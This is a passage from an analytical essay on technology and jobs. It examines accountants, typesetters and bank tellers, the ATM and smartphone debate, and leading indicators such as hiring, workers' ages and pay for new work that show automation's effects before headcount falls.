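The figure for accountants is harder to check. *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, in UCLA Anderson Review, cites a Bloomberg analysis of official data that found 1.6 million accountants, down 340,000 from about 1.94 million five years earlier. If there were 600,000 fewer in 1980 than at that earlier date, there were at most about 1.3 million in 1980. Total American employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015, so an occupation of 1.2 million would have gained 600,000 jobs just by keeping its share.

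The rise in accountants is therefore weak evidence that spreadsheets created accounting jobs, but better evidence that they did not destroy them, since the number of accountants roughly kept pace with the economy while software did much of their arithmetic. Neither figure measures how many clerks became accountants. The new jobs usually required a degree, so many clerks who lost their jobs could not have taken them.

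### Other reasons the numbers moved

Spreadsheets probably get too much of the blame for the loss of clerks' jobs. A spreadsheet recalculates figures, but accounting programs, which existed before VisiCalc, record transactions and reconcile bank statements. The number of bookkeepers grew quickly in the 1960s and much more slowly in the 1970s, when almost nobody had an electronic spreadsheet.

Changes in job titles also affect the count. Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, notes that "accountants and auditors" is a fairly stable census category, but that related finance categories appear and disappear. In 1982 the Bureau counted about 201,000 payroll clerks and 226,000 operators of bookkeeping and billing machines separately from bookkeepers. If an employer gave a bookkeeper one of those titles, or a new one such as "analyst", the number of bookkeepers would fall even if her work stayed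 the same.

Regulation increased demand for accountants. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, for example, made American public companies assess their controls over financial reporting, which created work for reasons unrelated to spreadsheets. Nobody has measured how many of the 600,000 jobs came from such rules.

More recently, the number of accountants has fallen for lack of recruits rather than lack of work. In 2021 it was 17 per cent below its 2019 peak, although companies were trying to hire as many as before (Fortune, 2022). Software may still have contributed by changing what students choose to study. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter find that new technology leads fewer students to major in accounting and more to major in finance.

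## Whether the workplace is still needed: typesetters and bank tellers

The fifth check is whether a machine speeds up work inside the workplace or lets customers, or workers in other occupations, bypass it. Spreadsheets changed how accountants spent their days, but clients still took their books to an accountant. Other machines let people get the result without using the old workplace.

Whether the workplace is still needed affects the value of the tasks that the machine can't do. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), Autor explains this with a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a product is useless if any step in making it fails. Suppose there are ten steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time. All ten then succeed about 35 per cent of the time, and perfecting the last step would raise that by only about 4 percentage points. If a machine makes the other nine steps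 succeed 99 per cent of the time, perfecting the last step adds about 9 points. The person who does the last step becomes more valuable, but only while customers still need that step.

Studies that define automation narrowly can miss bypassing. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016), for example, does not count an occupation as automated if it vanished because demand fell or its technology became obsolete, as happened to telegraph operators. Bessen also treats self-service, such as airline check-in kiosks, separately. It moves work to customers without necessarily reducing the labour per unit, so he sees no particular reason to expect major job losses overall. That may be right for the whole economy, but individual occupations can still disappear.

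Typesetters and bank tellers each faced both kinds of machine. The first kind left each occupation at least as large as before, and the second shrank it.

### The Linotype in the composing room

Until the 1880s compositors set nearly all type by hand. A compositor stood at a case with a compartment for each character, picked out metal letters one at a time and lined them up in a small tray. He spaced each line to fill the width of the column. After printing, he put every letter back in its compartment.

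The Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* began using in 1886, did this work from a keyboard. Each key released a small brass mould. When the line was full, the machine spaced it, cast it as a single bar of metal and returned the moulds to their places. One operator could do the work of several hand compositors, so a forecaster who looked only at how much of the work the machine took over would have expected the trade to collapse.

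Cheaper typesetting helped newspapers print more pages, and the number of compositors and typesetters in the American census rose from nearly 130,000 in 1910 to more than 180,000 in 1930. Rising demand alone would not have kept these jobs for printers, since the cotton mills had given most power-loom work to women and young people. The International Typographical Union accepted the Linotype but insisted that trained printers operate it, and these operators generally earned at least as much as hand compositors. Some older men who could not adapt lost their jobs in the 1890s.

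The union could insist on this partly because the machine stood in the same composing room where union members still set headlines and advertisements by hand and assembled the finished pages. A publisher could not get a newspaper out without them, even if other people operated the machine.

### When writers' keystrokes became type

Newspaper staff still typed every article twice, first the reporter on a typewriter and then the Linotype operator. Later inventions made the second typing faster. Punched tape could drive a Linotype without an operator at the keyboard, and in the 1960s computers began working out line breaks and hyphens. Phototypesetting replaced molten metal with letters exposed on film or photographic paper, which compositors cut up and pasted into pages. Publishers still needed a composing room for this work, although much of the old skill had gone.

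In the 1970s newspapers began giving reporters and editors computer terminals. The text they typed went straight to the phototypesetter, so nobody had to type it again. Software could then arrange whole pages on a screen, so nobody had to paste them up by hand.

Graphic designers bypassed typesetters in the 1980s. Bessen describes the old routine, in which a designer drew a page, sent it to typesetters to produce, marked changes on the result and sent it back. With desktop publishing software, designers could make the changes themselves and see them at once. A designer could be slower than a typesetter at setting type and still finish sooner, because the page no longer had to be sent back and forth. Comparing the cost of a typesetter's hour with the cost of a machine would have missed this saving.

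The number of typesetters fell and the number of graphic designers rose, but Bessen's 2015 article reports that the median designer's pay had been stagnant for 30 years, while the top tenth earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates. He blames schools and employers for failing to keep up with new design technology.

### What the New York printers could protect

In December 1962 the typographical union's New York local went on strike over pay, hours and automation, including punched tape. The city's main newspapers stopped for 114 days. The printers won higher pay and a 35-hour week, but four of the city's seven big dailies had disappeared by 1967. Television and the growth of the suburbs were also taking readers and advertisers, so the strike was at most part of the reason.

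In 1974 *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* signed an eleven-year contract that let them automate their composing rooms. In return they guaranteed lifetime jobs to the printers they already employed. The *Times* stopped using metal type in July 1978, and the number of printers fell as people retired or took buyouts.

Rupert Murdoch's company treated its London print workers more harshly. In January 1986 it moved four national newspapers to a new plant at Wapping, where journalists typed their articles directly into the computer system. It dismissed about 5,500 striking print workers, only some of whom were typesetters. At the end of that year the International Typographical Union, which had roughly 100,000 members in the 1950s, merged into the Communications Workers of America.

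The New York contract protected existing workers, but new ones could no longer start as apprentices and spend their lives in the trade. At Wapping, existing workers lost their jobs too. A warning in 1886 that typesetting would soon stop being a trade would have been wrong for at least two generations. The same warning in 1962 would have been right about the occupation, but a forecaster would also have needed to know about local contracts to say who would be hurt.

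### The cash machine and the branch

Bank tellers cash cheques, take deposits and pay out money. A Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed the first automated teller machine (ATM) in the United States in 1969, according to Conversable Economist. The first big push came in 1977, when Citibank spent heavily on installing machines across its branches, according to Oks's blog essay *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). *The New York Times* called it "a $50 million gamble". At a branch in Queens, most customers preferred to queue for a teller.

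Customers soon changed their minds. The machines worked at any hour, and a transaction cost 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller, according to Oks. Banks could also install ATMs in places where they were not allowed to open a branch, because an ATM did not legally count as one. The United States had about 31 ATMs per million people in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000.

According to Autor, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although their share of all workers fell. He and Bessen give the same two reasons. Machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them credit cards, loans and investments, which banks call relationship banking.

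Tellers' pay gives the second reason little support. Their median hourly pay rose 16 per cent, from $10.15 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* (2004) to $11.82 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* (2011), while consumer prices rose about 19 per cent. If banks had come to value tellers much more as salespeople, their pay should have risen faster than prices. Autor himself warned that a teller who could count money but not build relationships would do badly.

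The story has become a standard reply to fears of automation. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, have both used it. It usually rests on two figures that Bessen gives in his article. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers needed to run the average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. In a talk quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, he says 21 instead of 20.

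### Why the figures do not add up

The number of tellers is the number of branches multiplied by the tellers in each. If tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 while the number of branches rose by 43 per cent, the total fell by about 7 per cent (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), or by 11 per cent if each branch started with 21. Chace makes the same objection with round numbers in *The ATM automation meme*. A hundred branches with six tellers each employ 600, while 140 branches with four each employ 560. Extra branches could have made up for most of the tellers saved, but not all. They could not have doubled the number of tellers, which is what Autor said had happened in the talk Chace was criticising.

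The first problem is that the famous figures for tellers per branch probably count all branch employees. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) used census data on workplace size to estimate the number of employees per branch, including managers and loan officers. For commercial banks in the average urban market, it found about 20 in 1988 and a little over 13 in 2004. Bessen gives the same numbers for tellers, for the same years and kind of market.

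The national totals confirm that 13 tellers per branch is far too many. Banks and similar deposit-taking institutions employed 493,380 tellers in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The country had about 90,000 bank branches, so the average was five or six tellers per branch.

The number of bank branches also grew less than the figures for commercial banks suggest. Hannan and Hanweck report that commercial banks' branches increased by 39 per cent between 1988 and 2006, but savings associations, a kind of bank that specialised in home loans, lost many of theirs. Together the two had only 12 per cent more branches. When a commercial bank took over a savings association's branch, the number of tellers at commercial banks rose even though no one had created a job.

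As a rough example, savings associations had about 13 employees per urban branch in 1988. If they owned a quarter of all branches, the average across banks and savings associations was about 18, and it fell to about 13 by 2004. Since the number of branches grew by only 12 per cent, total branch staff would have fallen by about a fifth. Rural branches would not have made up the difference, because their staff per branch shrank just as much and their number grew slightly more slowly.

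A fall in branch staff between 1988 and 2004 is compatible with a rise in tellers between 1980 and 2010, partly because the figures cover different years. In *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, Lewis (2026) puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970. If Autor's 500,000 for 1980 is comparable, most of the famous doubling happened in the 1970s, when there were hardly any machines. Bessen notes that bank employment surged until the early 1980s, fell through the 1990s after a crisis among savings associations, and then grew again.

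Tellers may also have become a larger share of branch staff as other clerical work moved elsewhere. Credit unions, which Hannan and Hanweck's branch counts exclude, may have hired more tellers too. There are no figures for either possibility. The safest conclusion is that ATMs did not destroy tellers' jobs before 2010, but the evidence that they created any is weak.

### How much was deregulation?

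Chace argues that banks opened branches because the law changed. For much of the twentieth century, many states restricted branches within their borders, and banks had trouble opening them in other states. States relaxed their own rules in the 1980s and 1990s, and the federal Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed many of the barriers to branching across state lines.

Hannan and Hanweck measured part of this effect by comparing more than 2,000 local markets over time, allowing for differences in population, income, competition and, in some cities, traffic. After a state allowed banks to open branches anywhere within its borders, urban markets had about 10 per cent more branches and rural markets about 5 per cent more. These increases explain a substantial share of the growth in branches, but far from all of it.

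Their estimate does not cover the 1994 Act, which affected the whole country at about the same time, so their method can't separate its effect from those of other national changes. Most of the growth came after 1994, as Chace says, but the Act did not start the trend. The number of commercial bank branches grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1988 to 1994 and by 2 per cent a year from 1994 to 2006.

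Population also rose by 21 per cent between 1988 and 2005, and real disposable income by nearly 66 per cent. Hannan and Hanweck found that an urban market with 10 per cent higher income per person had about 6 per cent more branches. They thought ATMs might have made small branches more economical, but they could not measure the technology directly. They found that markets where branches per person grew fastest had the biggest reductions in staff per branch. This fits Bessen's account, but it would also happen if banks opened many small branches in supermarkets.

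Autor mentions deregulation only in passing. His two reasons may be right, but a forecaster could not have predicted the growth in tellers from the ATM alone. Demand for branches was unusually strong because the law had been holding it back, and few occupations have demand held back in this way.

### How many tellers are left

The number of tellers has fallen sharply since 2010, but published figures differ by hundreds of thousands because they count different things. Oks counts full-time employees, and his numbers match *Employed full time*, the official series in the St Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts all teller jobs, including part-time ones, while Data USA's *Tellers* counts people who work as tellers.

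| What the figure counts | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees, from 2010 | 332,000 | 183,000 (2025) | −45% |
| Full-time employees, from 2011 | 283,000 | 183,000 (2025) | −35% |
| All teller jobs, from 2011 | 544,150 | 339,200 (2025) | −38% |
| People working as tellers, from 2014 | 397,607 | 248,195 (2024) | −38% |

The first two rows come from the same series. The number of full-time tellers dropped by 49,000 in a single year, a suspiciously large change for a household survey, and a comparison that starts in 2010 makes the fall look worse. From 2011, the full-time count and the count of all teller jobs fell by similar proportions. Full-time employees held a little over half of all teller jobs in both 2011 and 2025, so part-time work explains most of the gap between the two series.

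Data USA describes its 38 per cent fall as an annual rate, but it is the total for the decade. Kiernan's article for the Burning Glass Institute, *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, gives a fall of nearly 30 per cent since 2010, with more than 340,000 jobs remaining. That implies there were fewer than 500,000 in 2010. The official count of all teller jobs was higher, so her estimate of the fall is probably too low.

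Vance said there were more bank tellers than "when the ATM was created", and Oks replied that there were far fewer. Oks is clearly right that the number has fallen sharply since 2010. Whether there are fewer tellers than in 1970 depends on the measure, because the 1970 figure of just under 300,000 falls between the latest count of people working as tellers and the latest count of teller jobs.

The number of full-time tellers has also recovered slightly since Oks's last data point. It was 164,000 in 2022 and 163,000 in 2023, then rose to 183,000 in 2025. Some of that rise could be survey noise. The Bureau still expects the number of teller jobs to fall by 13 per cent between 2025 and 2035, because fewer customers will need the counter, and video links and better ATMs will let each teller serve more people.

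### Was it the phone?

Oks argues that the iPhone displaced bank tellers because, unlike the cash machine, it made the branch unnecessary. ATMs took over some of a teller's tasks, but banking still depended on branches, so banks still had a use for tellers. With a banking app, customers could check a balance, deposit a cheque and pay a bill from anywhere. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Oks also points out that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, so the financial crisis does not obviously explain the later fall.

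The best test of this argument is *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025), which studied branch openings and closures from 2001 to 2023. Banks profit from branches partly because many depositors accept interest rates well below the market rate. The paper used the age, income, education and share ownership of people nearby to estimate how much of this profit each branch was likely to earn, then compared branches owned by the same bank in the same year.

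Banks were more likely to close branches where customers were well educated and owned shares. These customers tend to use digital banking and move their money when rates change, so they need a nearby branch less and are less valuable to it. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* reports that in recent years banks closed about 5 per cent of branches a year in the areas most sensitive to interest rates and less than 2 per cent in less sensitive areas.

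Mobile-phone location data also show that visits to large banks' branches fell by an average of 31 per cent between 2019 and 2021, and visits to small banks' branches by 15 per cent. In areas with many financially sophisticated residents, the falls were 6 percentage points larger for large banks and 10 points larger for small ones. The pandemic forced people to try banking from home, and branch closures then accelerated. Large banks closed nearly 8 per cent of their branches in the year from June 2020.

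This evidence supports the broad argument, with some limits. Narayanan and colleagues measure branches, not tellers. They take each bank's investment in technology as given, so their comparison is better at explaining which branches closed than how many would have stayed open without digital banking. It also does not separate the effect of phones from that of home computers. Branches multiplied even after online banking appeared in the 1990s, which favours Oks's emphasis on the phone, but the evidence for the iPhone in particular is mostly the timing of its release.

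Keil and Ongena (2020) found a smaller role for technology in *It's The End of Bank Branching As We Know It*, which examined 36 countries over 15 years and American counties and branches over 40. Countries with more technological progress closed more branches, but within the United States technology had little visible effect on which branches closed. Mergers and weak banks explained closures better than technology did at the country, county and branch levels.

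A merger can leave a bank with two branches close together and a reason to close one. Adams and Sherlund (2025) found in *Where's The Bank?* that the number of branches fell by 19 per cent between 2014 and 2024, while the average distance to the nearest one rose by no more than 0.28 miles, so many of the closed branches must have had another nearby. However, banks also merged before 2010, when the number of banks fell sharply but the number of branches kept growing. By the 2010s, banks had stopped replacing the branches they closed, most likely because of digital banking.

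Branch closures account for only about half of the lost teller jobs. The number of branches fell by about 22 per cent, from more than 90,000 in 2010 to roughly 70,000 in 2023. Teller jobs fell by 38 per cent over a slightly later period, so the remaining branches have about a fifth fewer tellers each. Fewer visits would lead banks to cut staff in the branches they keep as well as close others, but Oks concentrates on the closures and leaves out the staff cuts.

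### Who lost from the closures

Tellers leave their jobs often enough for banks to cut staff without many dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to shrink by about 4,500 jobs a year until 2035, but still to have about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. As with the telephone exchanges, much of the loss therefore falls on people whom banks would otherwise have hired.

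For tellers, the job was a way into finance without a degree. Kiernan finds that 83 per cent of tellers have no bachelor's degree and that only 4 per cent move into better-paid roles such as loan officer. Banks have created "universal banker" and "relationship banker" jobs, which combine a teller's work with selling and advice. Kiernan reports that these paid nearly $70,000 a year in the early 2010s and now pay about $52,000. Relationship banking was supposed to make tellers more valuable, but pay for these jobs has fallen as more branches have come to rely on them.

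The median pay of the tellers who remain was $43,030 in 2025, up 75 per cent since 2011, while consumer prices rose a little over 40 per cent. Low-paid workers in general had large raises after the pandemic, so bank technology may have had little to do with the tellers' raise.

### What people could see in 1977 and 2010

In 1977 an observer could see that Citibank's machines did a teller's most common tasks, but that customers still needed the branch. The machines could not open an account, arrange a loan or sort out a mistake, and shopkeepers wanted somewhere close and safe to deposit the day's takings. An observer using the bypass check would have expected fewer tellers per branch but been unsure about the total number of tellers, which depended on whether states would let banks open more branches.

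Vance recalls "very stark predictions" that hundreds of thousands of tellers would lose their jobs in the 1970s. Neither he nor Oks names anyone who made them, so they don't count as failed warnings under the scoring rule.

In 1997, *Potential employment effects of the restructuring of retail banking*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article, warned that supermarket branches and telephone banking could reduce bank jobs. Telephone banking was a bypassing technology, so the concern was justified, but the number of branches kept growing for another thirteen years. A telephone could not accept a cheque or show a statement. The check should therefore cover how many of the customers' reasons for visiting the workplace a new technology removes, and whether most customers already own that technology.

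By 2010 smartphones were spreading quickly and banks had begun to offer apps. Branch closures exceeded openings that year for the first time in the period that Narayanan and colleagues cover, and have every year since. These figures gave an earlier signal than the total number of teller jobs, which was 552,860 in 2004 and still 544,150 in 2011.

Public debate focused on the wrong machine. In June 2011 President Obama cited ATMs as an example of how businesses were managing with fewer workers, just as the number of tellers began to fall for a different reason. Economists corrected him by pointing to the growth in tellers. In October 2016 Bessen was still reporting that full-time-equivalent tellers had increased by 2 per cent a year since 2000, a rate that matches the official full-time count only if the period ends around 2010. By 2016 that count had fallen to 235,000, 14 per cent lower than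 in 2000.

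## What changes before headcount falls: pay, hiring and workers' ages

Economists went on citing the growth in bank tellers for years after it had stopped, partly because their data was old and partly because headcount reacts slowly to a machine. Employers usually shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave. The sixth check is therefore to look at leading indicators, which change before headcount does. The most useful are hiring, workers' ages, pay for new work, hours and output per worker.

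### Why headcount moves late

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and 20 per cent of them leave each year. Employers have to hire 20,000 a year to keep it at that size. If a machine leads them to hire only 10,000, vacancies fall by half immediately, while headcount falls by 10 per cent in the first year, to 90,000, and by 18 per cent after two years, to 82,000.

If *N* is the starting headcount, *q* the share of workers who leave each year and *H* the new number of hires, headcount after *t* years is

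*H*/*q* + (*N* − *H*/*q*) × (1 − *q*)ᵗ.

In the example, employment after t years is 50,000 + 50,000 × 0.8ᵗ. The occupation eventually loses half of its 100,000 jobs, but it takes about three years to lose the first 25,000.

Many occupations have lower turnover than the old telephone exchanges, where it was as high as 40 per cent a year. For 2016–26, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 4.7 per cent of American workers would leave the labour force each year and 6.4 per cent would change occupation. At that combined rate of 11.1 per cent, halving hires cuts headcount by less than 6 per cent in the first year. In the exchanges, it would have cut headcount by up to 20 per cent.

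The leaving rate can also change as an occupation shrinks. In the Bureau's model, a woman with a degree who works in a health occupation has an 8 per cent chance of leaving it in a given year if she is in her early twenties, and a 3 per cent chance if she is in her late forties. An occupation that stops recruiting young people loses the group most likely to leave, so headcount falls more slowly than the formula predicts until the older workers retire.

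*The Entry and Exit of Workers and the Growth of Employment* (Abowd, Corbel and Kramarz, 1996) found that French workplaces shrank by hiring less. Between 1987 and 1990, a workplace lost two people for every job it created or cut, but it hired three for each job created and only one for each job cut. *Are worker flows in France and the US so different?*, using newer and more complete data, finds that flows of French workers on permanent contracts look much like American ones, and it plays down the idea that job-protection laws make French firms shrink this way. Hiring figures give little warning when employers dismiss people instead, as Murdoch's company did at Wapping.

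The evidence is stronger for American routine jobs, in which most tasks follow set procedures. More than one in three adults had such a job in the late 1980s, and about one in four did by the early 2010s. In a VoxEU column, the economist Guido Matias Cortes and colleagues calculated that more than half of this fall would not have happened if the main rates of movement between work, unemployment and inactivity had stayed at their earlier levels, mostly because more people aged 16 to 34 would have entered routine jobs. Changes in how often people quit or lost these jobs explained very little of the fall.

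### Hires and vacancies

The Bureau's monthly survey of American employers counts job openings, hires and separations, meaning everyone who leaves a payroll. Its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 7.3 million openings and 5.1 million hires for July. The survey breaks these figures down by industry and workplace size but not by occupation, so tracking a single occupation requires job advertisements, which companies such as Lightcast collect.

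Hiring can weaken while headcount still grows. According to the Bureau's annual figures, employers hired 63.0 million people in 2025 and lost 62.8 million. They had hired 1.5 million more in 2024, so a fall of about 2 per cent was enough to reduce the yearly gain in jobs from well over a million to about 200,000.

Short contracts react first, as they did in translation after 2016.

Hiring also falls when fewer people quit, as often happens in a slump. If the leaving rate in the example dropped from 20 to 10 per cent and employers replaced everyone who left, they would also hire 10,000 people instead of 20,000, but headcount would stay at 100,000. A better measure is the number of hires for each person who leaves. It is 1 when employers replace everyone, and 0.5 in the first year of the shrinking occupation.

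An occupation can have thousands of projected openings a year while it shrinks, as bank tellers do, because the Bureau's *Occupational openings and separations* adds the expected change in jobs to the number of people expected to leave the occupation. These projections count positions employers are expected to fill over a year, while the monthly survey counts positions still open on the last business day of a month, so the two figures are not comparable.

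### Workers' ages

When an occupation cuts hiring, the average age of its workers should rise. Experienced workers tend to stay because their skills are worth less elsewhere, while young people choose other work or can't find openings. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is "Getting Old"*, tested this on 330 occupations covering all American employment between 1980 and 2005. The average age of all workers rose by 3.3 years as the baby boomers got older. For each percentage point that an occupation's share of total employment fell, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years, and the share aged 16 to 29 fell by a further 2.7 percentage points.

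They also scored each occupation on how routine its tasks were in 1980, before most offices had computers. Occupations one standard deviation more routine than average aged about half a year more than the rest. This result is closer to a forecast because the score predates the change. But half a year over a quarter of a century would be hard to spot in a single occupation.

The 0.78 figure is not much help for small occupations either. Tellers made up about half a per cent of American employment in 1980, so even losing every teller job would imply only about 0.4 years of extra ageing, compared with a typical difference between occupations of two years. Autor and Dorn measured ageing and shrinking over the same 25 years, so their results cannot establish which came first.

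Telephone operators are better evidence of timing. The share of operators who were young, white, American-born women more than halved between the 1920 and 1940 censuses, before the total number of operators nationwide fell sharply.

The share of recent recruits should change faster than average age. In the example of 100,000 workers, people hired within the past year make up 20 per cent of the workforce at first, and 11 per cent a year after hiring halves. The share then gradually returns to 20 per cent as the occupation settles at its new size, so a normal age profile may mean only that the shrinking is over.

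Censuses and large household surveys record both age and occupation, but estimates for small occupations need several years of data. Longer training and later retirement can also make an occupation older, so its ages should be compared with those of all workers. A shortage of recruits has the same effect, as the accountants' case suggests, but in a shortage vacancies stay high and pay tends to rise. If employers no longer want recruits, vacancies and pay should both weaken.

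Age also affects which jobs workers can move into. Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets and found that places with more routine jobs lost more of them. For young workers with some college education, growth in better-paid jobs mostly made up for the loss. Older workers, and people without any college education, mostly ended up in lower-paid work such as cleaning and personal services.

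### Pay for new work

Pay for new work can change long before anyone loses a job. Hand-loom weavers' pay was falling at least fourteen years before their numbers did. Rates for new work appear in freelancers' price lists, job advertisements and union agreements, while official pay statistics mostly report the average or median for everyone in the occupation.

Average pay can rise while every worker's pay falls. Suppose 50 clerks earn $15 an hour and 50 earn $25, an average of $20. If everyone takes a 4 per cent cut and 40 of the lower-paid clerks leave, the remaining 60 earn $22.40 on average, 12 per cent more than before. Inflation, minimum wages and an influx of new workers can also change pay when technology hasn't changed.

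Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, avoided the problem with averages by following individual people. To work out when new technology reached each occupation, they started with breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. They used GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, then measured how closely each patent's text matched the descriptions of those tasks.

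A patent counted as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembled the occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting, meaning that it should help people do the work, if it resembled the non-routine ones. The same invention can be both. A method for copying DNA was labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians. Each patent counted towards the industry of the firm that received it, in the year of issue, so the measure can rise for clerks in one industry while staying flat for clerks in another.

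Patents on automatic order processing surged in the 1990s, and order clerks' hourly pay then fell by about 20 per cent compared with other clerical workers. The timing is approximate, because firms may use an invention years before or after they receive the patent.

Kogan and colleagues then linked the measure to Social Security earnings records for Americans aged 25 to 55 between 1981 and 2016. When labour-saving exposure rose from the median to the 90th percentile, a worker's earnings over the next five years were 2.2 to 2.9 per cent lower. By comparison, growth in five-year earnings dropped by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession. Average pay in the affected groups implied a loss of only 0.4 per cent, so most of the damage did not show up in the averages.

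A similar increase in exposure to inventions that helped people do their work raised an occupation's total pay by 9.1 per cent over a decade, mostly because employers hired more people. Newcomers earned more, but workers who already had the job earned 1 to 1.7 per cent less over five years. The best-paid 5 per cent lost 4.6 per cent, while workers aged 25 to 35 lost almost nothing, probably because new tools made old skills less valuable. The newcomers' gain is less certain, because the sample was small and people who choose to enter a growing job may differ from those already in it. Even so, a prediction that existing workers will lose out can come true while hiring and headcount both look healthy.

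More than half of the average loss from labour-saving inventions came from people who changed employer and took a large pay cut, probably because they had lost their jobs. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, studied why such people do badly. They used online vacancies to measure how much each occupation's software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with a survey of workers who had lost jobs through no fault of their own.

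Among workers who lost their jobs, those from the occupations whose requirements grew most had the largest falls in earnings. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They attribute the result to people who changed occupation. Vacancies in their old occupation demanded skills they lacked, so they took lower-paid work where the skills they had were still useful.

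A recession could produce much the same pattern. Huckfeldt finds that people who change occupation after losing a job initially lose more than twice as much in earnings as those who don't, and explains this with a model in which employers become choosier in recessions. This could explain Braxton and Taska's result, but only if the recession did the most harm to the occupations whose software requirements were growing fastest.

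Pay can also grow more slowly for people who keep their jobs. Cortes (2019) reports in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* that men who stayed in routine jobs had slower long-run wage growth than men who left, including those who moved to lower-skilled manual work.

### Hours and output per worker

Employers can cut hours before they cut jobs. If an occupation loses 5 per cent of its work, a 40-hour week can become a 38-hour week with no change in headcount. Household surveys record hours worked, but the American survey counts anyone with at least an hour's paid work in the week as employed, so a freelance translator whose orders halve stays in the headcount. Falling hours are an early but unreliable sign, because hours also fall at the start of almost any downturn.

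Output per worker can change even earlier. Productivity statistics usually cover whole industries, so the best source for a single occupation may be an employer's own figures, such as calls per operator. In American cotton weaving, output per worker rose throughout the nineteenth century while the number of weavers grew. Rising output per worker is therefore a warning only when it grows faster than sales.

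The money value of output can also mislead, because it may fall when prices do, as probably happened in Chinese translation in 2025. In *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (2021), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used patents from 1850 to 2010 and found that innovation in an industry went with higher output per worker but a smaller share of income for workers.

### Separating the machine from other causes

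Recessions, higher interest rates and offshoring (moving work abroad) can all reduce hiring without any new machine. The usual remedy is to compare occupations exposed to the machine with unexposed ones in the same firm, place and period. A slump or a rise in interest rates affects both groups, so the difference between them is a better estimate of the machine's effect.

Suppose a firm's hiring falls by 30 per cent in exposed occupations and by 12 per cent in the others, a gap of 18 percentage points. If hiring in the exposed occupations was already falling behind by 10 points over an equally long period before the machine arrived, the machine can account for only the remaining 8 points.

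The VoxEU column gives figures for a comparison of this kind. They are the rates at which unemployed people found work in the same broad type of job as before:

| Previous job | Earlier expansion | 2009–12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | 23.1% | 13.9% | −40% |
| Routine office | 15.8% | 7.9% | −50% |
| Non-routine manual | 14.0% | 11.3% | −19% |
| Non-routine professional | 14.8% | 11.7% | −21% |

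If the weak economy cut every group's rate by about a fifth, the rate fell by about a further quarter for routine manual workers and by more than a further third for routine office workers. But the recession probably did not hit every group equally, since factories and building sites shed many workers. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu also estimate in *Disappearing Routine Jobs* that better automation alone explains a relatively small part of the fall in routine employment and the changes that went with it.

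Kogan and colleagues used a stricter method, comparing each worker in a given year with people of the same age and similar past earnings, either in other occupations in the same industry or in the same occupation in other industries. This removes the influence of anything that affected a whole industry or occupation at once.

Inventors may aim at jobs whose pay is already unusually high, as Allen argues happened with the power loom. To test this, Kogan and colleagues checked whether workers' past earnings growth predicted their later exposure to new technology, and found little sign that it did. They also predicted each industry's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, which should not depend on the pay of the industry's clerks, and got similar results.

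Comparing jobs within one firm doesn't fully rule out interest rates as the cause of a fall in hiring. A firm that postpones expansion when rates rise may stop hiring software developers but keep replacing accountants who leave. One useful test is how the same two groups fared the last time rates rose, before the machine existed.

Offshoring is harder to separate from automation, because work that follows clear rules is easy both to send abroad and to automate. Autor and Dorn treat the two together. To separate them for the cotton mills, Bessen estimated how many workers the mills would have needed without foreign competition. Another approach is to count the labour used per unit of output across all countries. A machine reduces it, while moving the work to a cheaper country may leave it unchanged or even raise it.

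Comparing exposed workers with others in their industry can overstate how much poorer the exposed workers became, because the others may gain from the machine. Kogan and colleagues found that when an industry innovated, workers there whose own tasks were unaffected earned more. If exposed workers' earnings fall by 2 per cent and the other workers' earnings rise by 1 per cent, the comparison gives a loss of 3 per cent. That figure is a fair measure of how far the exposed workers fell behind, but their own earnings fell by 2 per cent.

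## How well earlier forecasts did

Forecasters cannot separate a machine's effect from other causes, because that takes data from after the machine arrives. A fair test of forecasting therefore uses predictions published in advance about named occupations, with the date, time horizon and measure needed to score them.

The official American projections do best on this test, but only slightly better than assuming that each occupation will keep growing or shrinking as it did in the previous decade. Forecasters who based their predictions on what machines could do have been right about many of the machines but less accurate about jobs, mostly because they expected losses too early or in too many occupations.

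### How the official projections work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations, and its *Occupational Outlook Handbook* explains them to people choosing a career. The Bureau first projects total employment with a model of the whole economy. According to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*, it then projects employment in about 200 industries separately and makes the figures add up to that total.

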